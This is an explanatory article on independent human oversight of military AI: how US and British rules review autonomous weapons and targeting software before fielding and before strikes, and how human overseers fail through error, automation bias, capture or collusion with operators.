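# Independent human oversight of military AI and the risk of collusion between overseers and operators

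## Who reviews what when a military uses AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, to rank options for commanders and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets. Independent human oversight of military AI means that people outside the unit using a system check the system, how the unit uses it, or both. They can do this before the system enters service, or before or after a particular strike. Oversight fails when these reviewers make mistakes or begin to cover for the unit. Outsiders may be unable to tell which happened, because in both cases the file can show that a reviewer approved a strike that went wrong.

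The pace of recent campaigns makes checking hard. US Central Command said it hit over 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, an average of more than one every 90 seconds. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes that pace partly to AI-assisted systems.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

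An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Navy has had one since 1980. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. Normally a person controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun then picks and engages targets by itself. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the Phalanx to argue that such weapons still involve human judgement: a commander authorises the gun's use and a sailor turns the mode on. (Horowitz worked in the office at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, that rewrote its policy on these weapons in 2023. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

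A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. The US Air Force tried such software in an exercise it described in July 2025, pairing people with AI along the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The exercise's stated purpose, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), was to measure how the machine could support the human decision-maker without replacing him.

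The boundary between the two is not always clear. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, people directed the drone towards the station and its software then appears to have chosen what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders found no antenna for contact with an operator and concluded that the drone had guided itself entirely.

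Governments have argued over the definition of autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on it even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair explained that the report's working description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. An overseer who applied the same test would treat a drone with an autonomous mode as an autonomous weapon even if the unit promised never to switch the mode on. The report does not bind anyone yet. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding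 treaty.

### In the loop, on the loop

Officials usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", meaning one decision cycle. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on that person's command. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. If nobody can either command the weapon to fire or override it, the human is "out of the loop".

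The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are handy but rather weak. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no standard for what the person does. An operator of the Army's C-RAM, a gun system against incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is formally in the loop because they certify each target, but a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes says this is close to the limit of what people can react to in so short a time. DiNapoli and Horowitz both want to drop the terms but disagree on what should replace them. DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control" as the standard for targeting. Horowitz, writing a year earlier, explains that the US government has consistently opposed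 that phrase because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, and he prefers to ask for human judgement before the use of force.

The person in or on the loop is normally part of the unit carrying out the mission. Neither position addresses this, though it matters more for independent oversight than their disagreement does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for civilian as well as other uses, separates a "task layer" from an "oversight layer". In its hospital example, a radiologist who reads a brain scan with an AI tool does the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses oversees it. A pilot who watches an armed drone and can call it off is doing the task, like the first radiologist, so he isn't a check on his own unit, however careful and well trained he is.

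### Who does what, and when

Four roles recur in military uses of AI. The operator is the person or unit that uses the AI system or weapon. The commander authorises the mission and is accountable for it. The overseer checks the operator, the system or both, and does not carry out the mission. The supplier builds the system and often keeps changing it after delivery. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* separately names those who authorise, direct and operate such weapons, and requires appropriate care from all of them.

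An overseer can step in at three moments. The first is before fielding, when the overseer checks whether the system works and whether troops can use it lawfully. There is time for this review, but no actual target to examine. The second is before a strike, when the overseer examines a particular case. With a decision-support system, the case is a named building, vehicle or person. With an autonomous weapon it often cannot be, because the environment triggers the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the user does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack when activating such a weapon. The overseer can then review only the limits on its use, including which types of target it may attack, over what area and for how long, whether civilians are there, and whether anyone can switch it off.

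After a strike, the overseer compares what happened with what the unit expected. This review comes too late for the people hit, but no one can judge the system by its results any earlier.

Reviews at different times cannot replace one another, partly because the system changes between them. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* cites the computer scientist David Parnas's observation in the 1980s that programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software in the field. Some newer systems can keep learning from new data while in use, so the version a reviewer approved may no longer exist. Later monitoring is not guaranteed either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and those on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according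 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The parts of independence

Independent review is a check by an overseer whose orders, career, information and judgement do not depend on the operator. It is easy to write "independent" into a regulation, so it helps to split the term into parts that someone can verify separately.

| Part | What to ask | Where to look |
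|---|---|---|
| Orders | Can the operator's commander tell the overseer what to review, or to stop? | The reporting line on paper, and who phones whom |
| Career and pay | Who writes the overseer's evaluation and decides the next posting? | Personnel files |
| Information | Does the overseer see the raw material, or what the operator selects from it? | Access rights and logs |
| Technical knowledge | Can the overseer tell when the system is likely to be wrong? | Training records, results on test cases |
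| Power to stop | What happens to the mission when the overseer objects? | Past objections and their outcomes |

Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to have both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to take it. Rank is a bigger obstacle in armed forces than in a hospital audit, since the person under review may outrank the reviewer. Understaffing can also leave overseers without the knowledge they need. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible-AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

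An invented strike shows how a reviewer can have some parts of independence without the others. A task force's software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as a rocket store. The operator, a captain, prepares the file, and the task force commander wants to strike before dawn. First a major has to review the file. She belongs to an inspection office in the capital, and only that office can give her orders. She has trained on the software and knows that it tends to mistake stacked pipes for rocket tubes. If she objects, the strike waits until a general above the task force decides. She is therefore fully independent on three of the five parts.

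But the file contains only three still images and the software's confidence score. The drone also recorded video the previous afternoon of families carrying sacks of flour out of the warehouse. That video is on the captain's server. The major has no login and approves the strike without seeing it.

If the overseer has the login, she can see the flour. But she has lived in the task force's headquarters for five months, and its commander writes the report on which her promotion depends. She may hold the strike anyway, as plenty of officers would, but a design that relies on her bravery is a poor one. If her career is also safe but she can only advise, she may write a correct memo and the aircraft will still take off on time. An overseer who meets four of the five requirements may therefore be no check at all, depending on which one is missing.

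### Unity of command

Under the principle of unity of command, armies give each mission one commander, who directs all the forces in it and is responsible for the result. Two commanders who could issue contradictory orders under fire would lose time and lives, and each could blame the other afterwards. International discussion of autonomous weapons relies on the same idea. The 2019 guiding principles quoted by Boulanin and colleagues tie accountability to a "responsible chain of human command and control", and Horowitz holds that the commander who authorised a mission stays accountable even if an autonomous aircraft picks out enemy bombers itself.

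An overseer who can stop a strike can weaken the responsibility that keeps commanders careful. Suppose the major reviewing a strike on a warehouse holds the attack, and rockets stored there kill soldiers the next morning. The commander will ask why he should answer for someone else's decision. If the major instead lets the attack through and it kills civilians, the commander can point to her signature. Advocates of oversight tend to give this objection too little weight.

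This argument is not decisive, though. Commanders already fight under limits they did not write, such as rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force), and are still considered to be in command. A hold that lasts only until a common superior decides also leaves one person in charge, one level up. The hold does cause delay, which is usually acceptable for a warehouse but not for a gun defending a base against mortar fire. Checks before fielding and after a strike cause much less trouble because they take no decision away from the commander during a mission.

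### Four failures that look alike

In another version of the warehouse case, the major does have the video, and the strike kills eleven civilians. The log shows that she opened the file at 02:14 and approved it at 02:16. At least four different explanations fit that log.

She may have made an honest error by misreading blurred footage that she examined properly. The remedy is clearer evidence, more time, better training or a better screen. Punishment does little and can hide the cause. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli, who retells the case, notes that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced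 any known consequences. An inquiry that examines only the operator or the overseer will miss faults in the supplier's design, and replacing a captain does not fix them.

She may instead have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which experimenters can measure. In that case, she never played the video because the score was high. More evidence would not help, since she ignored what she had. Her routine would have to change, for instance by having her record her own view before she sees the score. Her superiors can also use seeded test cases, which are known to be wrong and placed among the real ones to see whether she stops them.

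Capture is a slower process, in which overseers gradually adopt the views and interests of the people they check, without any agreement between them. After five months in the headquarters, the major watches the video, sees the sacks and reasons as the task force does, that fighters eat too and that the task force knows the area. She is sincere, and neither a lecture on honesty nor a course on the software would fix the problem. Rotating overseers out before they settle in might help, together with a back-check, in which a second overseer from elsewhere repeats the review of a sample of her cases.

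Collusion is an agreement, spoken or tacit, in which an overseer approves or conceals something they should have stopped or reported. Here the major sees the families and knows that the strike is wrong, but approves it because the captain kept quiet about an earlier mistake of hers. Fear and loyalty can have the same effect as a favour. Better evidence and training would not help, because the major already knew the strike was wrong. It helps to have overseers whom the operator cannot choose, records that neither of them can alter, protection for anyone who reports the agreement, and penalties for those who make it, because these make collusion harder to arrange and riskier to continue.

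A single log entry isn't enough to distinguish honest error, automation bias, capture and collusion. An overseer prone to honest error should miss hard cases whatever the software recommends, whereas one with automation bias should do better when the recommendation is hidden. Under capture, a back-check would find disagreements that consistently favour the unit, with no sign of concealment. Collusion is harder to detect, because a major who is working with the captain can stop every seeded case if he tells her which ones they are. A perfect score on tests that the operator knows about is therefore weak evidence of anything. One category can also lead to another. A major who carelessly approves a case then has something to hide, and if the captain has noticed, he can offer his silence in exchange for her cooperation.

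## Reviewing a weapon or AI tool before it is fielded

Before troops receive a new weapon, lawyers normally assess whether its use would be lawful, testers check whether it works, and senior officials decide whether to approve it. Someone should then monitor it in service, because suppliers change the software and enemies change their behaviour. Reviewers have more time before a weapon is fielded than before a strike, so independence ought to be easiest to arrange at this stage. The United States has written rules for each step, but several of the officials who apply them are also responsible for getting new weapons built.

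| Step in the US system | Who does it | Whom they answer to | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers of the service that wants the weapon, with the Pentagon's General Counsel | Their service; the General Counsel answers to the Secretary of Defense | Approval, which requires a completed review |
| Developmental testing | The programme office and its contractors | Their service, under the Pentagon's research chief | Nothing directly |
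| Operational testing | The service's test agency, under the Pentagon's test director | The director answers to the Secretary and reports to Congress | Weak test plans for major programmes |
| Senior approval | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Secretary of Defense | Development or fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver |
| Monitoring | The service that owns the weapon | Its own leadership | Nothing directly, though the test director can order new tests |

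### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they develop or acquire. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty creates no body to check their conclusions, and states need not publish them. Because each state reviews its own weapons, any independence has to come from where it places the reviewing lawyers within its government.

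The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Its main rules on autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The military service that wants the weapon is responsible for the legal review, and the General Counsel, the department's chief lawyer, coordinates it. A preliminary review must be ready before formal development begins and a full one before fielding. Modifying a weapon also requires a legal review. The directive does not give the lawyers a veto. The officials who approve a weapon verify that a review "has been completed", and under a separate paragraph, the services may support only weapons that are consistent with the law.

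A lawyer can assess a new rifle bullet from its design and some firing tests. For an autonomous weapon, the assessment may depend on how often its software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, and whether it does so more often in snow or among farm buildings. Only testers can measure these error rates. A lawyer who receives the developer's summary instead of the test data has to judge the weapon on evidence the developer selected.

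A review also needs enough time. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against drones. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers generally have 10 days after they receive the necessary information. That may be plenty for a net gun but too little for a system that picks its own targets. Lawyers keep some leverage because the 10 days start only once they have the information. These details may have changed since then, because Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

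### Testing and the operational test office

Developmental testing checks, during design, whether a system meets its specification. The programme office and the contractor usually do much of it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees this testing. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. For an autonomous weapon, those conditions should include an opponent trying to fool it.

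Each service has an agency for operational testing, and a civilian in the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, supervises them. Of everyone in the American process, the director comes closest to an independent overseer. Congress created the post in 1983 because it doubted that the services would report bad results about weapons they wanted to buy. The President appoints the director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The director answers directly to the Secretary of Defense, not to the officials who develop or buy weapons, and reports to Congress every year. By law, a major programme cannot enter full production until the director has told the Secretary and the defence committees in Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

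The director must report the findings but cannot veto the purchase. The Secretary can still buy a weapon after a damning report, though Congress will know about it. Under Directive 3000.09 the director also approves operational test plans, but only for major programmes and others designated for the office's oversight. A cheap drone or piece of targeting software may cost too little to count as major. The service must still test it, however it buys it, but unless it is designated, nobody outside the service has to approve the test plan.

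An office can also become less independent without any change to its reporting line. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office down to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. His memorandum justified the cut by calling the functions he was removing redundant or beyond what the law required. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's budget by two-thirds. The director can still write to Congress, but with fewer people to attend trials and read raw data, the office will have to rely more on what the services tell it. That weakens two parts of its independence, information and technical knowledge.

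### Two rounds of senior approval

Directive 3000.09 adds a special review for some autonomous weapons. Before formal development, three officials must all approve the weapon: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees weapons buying, must approve it in place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

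In the first round, the officials examine the design. They verify that it will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for input if it cannot. The design also has to account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and the service has to have a plan for testing. In the second round, the officials look for evidence that the service has tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that trained operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. By then the service should also have a monitoring regime in place.

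None of these officials belongs to the unit that will use the weapon, so they meet one part of the test for independence. But they all work under the Secretary of Defense, and the research and acquisition chiefs have their own programmes to deliver. The test director and the General Counsel send representatives to a working group that supports the review, but they do not sign the approval. Everyone in the group is a federal employee or an active-duty service member.

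The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same two conditions
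- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects

The Navy's Phalanx gun fits the exemption for defending crewed ships, and many counter-drone guns should also fit one of the defensive exemptions. The main checks on these weapons before fielding are the legal review, the safety review and the tests, and Hegseth's memorandum speeds up both reviews.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is the hardest to apply. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank those selected and time the shot, provided that an operator selects the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a group, but a model of tank does not. The Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was semi-autonomous if its target was the station, which people selected. If the target was the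 propane tanks, the software seems to have selected them, and an American weapon that worked this way would need both rounds of senior review. A military service that wanted to avoid the review would have an incentive to describe the target as the station.

Services must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and they may ask the working group for advice. Critics in Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was still unclear which person or agency decides whether a review is needed.

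In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver provision covers the senior approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. It does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so those should still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

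Outsiders know little about how often any of this happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, then seven years old. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or those that did had received waivers. According to Human Rights Watch, an official would not comment on individual systems when campaigners asked again in January 2023. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators may by now know more than the public. A review that never rejects a weapon could still be genuine, since services may drop weak proposals before submitting them, but outsiders can't tell without figures on submissions, refusals and waivers.

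### A human in the loop is not a requirement

American policy does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor contains the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text kept that approach. A commander can satisfy the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

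The Joint Chiefs of Staff have since revised their targeting doctrine, in April 2026, without announcing it. A June Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, disclosed the changes. In a new chapter on the future, the Joint Chiefs foresee a move from systems in which a human starts the action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and say the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and call for clear ethical guidelines, but do not supply them. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war.

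When asked about the text, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless "AI" excludes older automatic guns. The official was also describing current practice, which the department can change without breaking its own directive.

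Doctrine affects the review because senior officials have to verify before fielding that a weapon's doctrine and training, as well as its hardware, allow for human judgement. If monitoring becomes the normal human role in official doctrine, a weapon that allows only monitoring will look appropriate to them.

### The update ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. No new version had been made public by early December, but one may exist, since the Joint Chiefs' targeting doctrine also went unannounced for two months. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the one to use.

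The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a general policy that calls for faster adoption and fewer unnecessary barriers, but also for rigorous testing and for commanders to remain accountable. It does not require the Pentagon either to keep the two rounds of review or to drop them.

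Readers have drawn opposite conclusions about the memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum removes guardrails, and regards its references to constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it among the signs that the administration has become more careful after leaving AI companies largely alone. The memorandum's wording does not settle the disagreement, because it does not address the exemptions, the waiver or the list of people who must sign, which will determine how much review remains.

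After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms, the administration wants to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can materially modify an AI system the troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to keep suppliers from interfering with missions, but the requirement could also help reviewers, whatever the new directive contains. It would stop suppliers from replacing an approved model with an untested one unannounced, provided the official who approves the change asks for a test first.

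In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would put the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The review now rests on a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite. A law would be harder to undo, but the draft assigns much of the testing work to the test office that faces the two-thirds cut.

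### Monitoring after release

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses, and Directive 3000.09 sets rules for when either changes. The service that owns the weapon must work with the research chief and the test director to monitor it for changes in design or operating environment that call for more testing. After each software change, tests should confirm that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

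Those rules apply to weapons. For military AI more broadly, the department relies on principles and guidance. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) report of 14 October 2026 examined how far the department had put them into practice. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge of that work had filled only three of its ten posts. A council that was supposed to coordinate across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. When the council resumed, it still had no charter, although the department had told it in the plan, four years earlier, to formalise its role through one.

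The GAO questioned ten parts of the department (KJZZ calls them projects). Four had run into problems during the council's absence that more collaboration might have eased, and six thought that shared resources and good practice would help them. An unfinished item in a plan does not prove that any weapon is unsafe, and the 64 efforts are not equally important. The three that did not know whether anyone would monitor their system are more serious, because a service cannot retest after a change that nobody noticed.

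Earlier audits had found related gaps. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in November 2024 that others in the Pentagon were unclear about the roles of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office because key policy documents were late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which makes it difficult to place skilled overseers where they are needed.

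The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in the 2026 report, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. But officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was being reorganised. The office answered to the Deputy Secretary until 2025, when the department placed it under the research chief. The office's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it work much faster. The change may speed up the delivery of tools, but under Directive 3000.09 the office must also evaluate the AI in autonomous weapons and advise the Secretary about it. It now does this from inside the organisation that develops the department's technology and whose head signs the first approval.

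### The British approach

The UK is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons. Military lawyers carry out the reviews at its doctrine centre, which is outside the organisation that buys equipment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, for AI.

JSP 936 covers AI throughout the ministry, including decision-support tools that would fall outside the American directive. Under it, teams should assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for applying the rules there. A British targeting program should therefore have at least a risk assessment and a named official accountable for applying the rules to it, while an American one can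 go without the senior review because it is not a weapon.

The weakness of the British scheme is its reporting line. A Responsible AI Senior Officer belongs to the organisation whose projects need approval, and so shares its budget and deadlines. The US review brings in three officials from outside the programme, but it covers few weapons. A country that combined the wider British scope with outside reviewers would have a stronger system than either, though it would need many more reviewers. The British scheme is also not yet mature. A UK Ministry of Defence (2025) report on these officers' work described it as the start of a journey.

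### The Pentagon's case for speed

The administration argues that slow approval also kills people. A base without a working counter-drone gun remains vulnerable while it waits for approval. The September memorandum therefore directs officials to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. If one service has already cleared a system for the same use, another cannot repeat the safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals.

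Much of this is sensible. A second team that repeats identical tests learns little, and a time-limited approval forces someone to review the tool again. Two provisions deserve more caution. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads counter-drone work. A written refusal is useful evidence later, but if approvals need no equivalent explanation, a busy official will find it easier to approve. Prior clearance is also less reassuring for AI than for a gun mount. Software that worked over a desert base may do worse beside a city airport, where there are hobby drones and birds, so "the same use" must mean similar surroundings as well as a similar purpose.

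Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, goes further. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter that they will decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat (quoted in MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Internal deadlines followed within two months (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

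They have a point, because trials don't reproduce the disorder of war, and many weapons have passed them and then performed poorly in the field. But although combat quickly reveals missed targets, evidence about civilians whom the software mistook for fighters is slow and patchy. Combat also comes too late to serve as the first check. Directive 3000.09 counts operational use of a prototype as fielding, so an autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs its senior approvals, or a waiver, before it is used in combat.

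### How review before fielding fails

Developers may end up testing their own work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new structure in which the office that leads technology development also runs developmental testing, and the task force that trains with and deploys the systems runs operational testing. A separate Senate proposal would give a new autonomous systems command its own authority over operational tests. The test director may still oversee some of these programmes, but the people running the tests would want the systems to succeed.

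A developer's own tests can mislead even when no one cheats. Engineers tend to test the situations they had in mind when they designed the system, which are the ones it handles well. An outsider can look for this by asking who chose the test cases and whether the report lists any failures. A stronger check is to have another team assemble cases the developer has never seen. If the system scores 96% on the developer's cases and 78% on the new ones, the original tests were a poor guide to how it would perform in the field.

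Some tools never reach the senior review because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, to unarmed platforms or to cyber capabilities. Software that wrongly flags a flour warehouse as a rocket store can therefore escape that review, even though it has more influence on what is hit than the weapon does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Critics could reasonably reply that this would overload the three senior Pentagon officials who conduct the review, since they would have to examine every map display. A narrower rule would cover software that nominates or ranks targets and exclude software that only displays information. An inspector can measure the gap in a given force by listing every program that helped choose the targets of its last hundred strikes and asking for each program's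 review file.

The remaining failure is updating a system without retesting it. An inspector can detect this by comparing the version number in the test report with that of the software in the field. The department has begun to require better software records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. It requires teams to record the AI models they use to write or test software, and requires a human to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. Following these rules does not establish that an updated system still recognises a tractor, because they cover how people produce the code.

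Even a retest can miss the problem if it produces only one overall score. Suppose a test set contains 900 images of military trucks and 100 of farm vehicles. The approved version misses 45 trucks and wrongly flags 2 farm vehicles as targets, so it is right 95.3% of the time. After an update, it misses 20 trucks but wrongly flags 9 farm vehicles. Its accuracy has risen to 97.1%, but it now flags farm vehicles more than four times as often. The service could sincerely call this an improvement within the existing approval and send nothing to the senior reviewers. The reviewers would have grounds to object only if the service had to report false alarms about civilian objects separately.

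## Reviewing a proposed strike

Software that passes every test before fielding will still sometimes mistake a civilian building for a military one, so someone has to examine the particular target before a strike. How thoroughly they can do this depends mainly on how much time they have. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike in advance, and dynamic targeting, in which they deal with a target that turns up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The April 2026 revision does not seem to be public, so some details may have changed.

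### A deliberate strike

Suppose the task force now has several days to decide whether to strike the warehouse that software flagged as a rocket store. An analyst opens an electronic target folder for the imagery, coordinates, legal information and an account of what the building does for the enemy. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse joins a list of candidate targets. Everyone involved up to this point may work for the force that wants to strike.

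Outsiders can first become involved at the vetting stage, when intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, check whether the force has understood what the building is and point out reasons for caution. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule that staff should not send a folder for vetting unless it covers possible collateral damage and any intelligence the strike would gain or lose. The agencies are the most independent reviewers in the procedure because they have their own sources and do not belong to the task force.

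But vetting is optional, and the commander decides whether to ask for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that the force may have misidentified or that may have both civilian and military uses. They argue that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take analysts away from the riskiest cases. That is a fair argument, but selective vetting depends on the same folder that vetting is meant to check. If the analyst has missed the families who collect flour from the warehouse, the folder will show no civilian use, and the commander will have no reason to ask for vetting. Even an unfavourable answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

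A board or similar body in the commander's own organisation then validates the target by confirming that it serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also check the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Trained specialists estimate the collateral damage each suitable weapon would cause. If the expected damage exceeds the limits for that region, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Doubts from the intelligence agencies do not by themselves move the decision to that level.

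The commander's legal adviser, a military lawyer known as a staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of target and the forces assigned to it. For the warehouse, the lawyer has to answer roughly these questions:

- Is it a military objective? It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy moved the rockets out last week, the answer may now be no.
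- Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage?
- What precautions could reduce that harm? The force might use a smaller weapon, or strike at an hour when nobody comes for flour.
- Do the rules of engagement or any special restriction forbid the attack?

All four depend on facts that other people supply. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that someone who cannot see how unreliable an AI system's inferences are ends up applying the law to information they cannot test. A lawyer who receives the label "rocket store" and three still images is in that position, however good their legal reasoning. Under the doctrine, commanders should consult the lawyer, but the lawyer has no veto. How freely a lawyer can give unwelcome advice also depends on whom they report to.

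Finally, the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, or delegates that approval. The intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if a long time has passed since validation. Buildings change use, and old files don't show it. (The school in Minab, Iran, that a missile hit on the first day of the 2026 campaign had once stood inside a military compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Military Times.)

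### When the target may drive away

Suppose the software flags a truck near the warehouse as a rocket launcher, and the truck could leave within fifteen minutes. Staff have to find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, attack and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards as for a deliberate strike but accept that the force may know less about the target.

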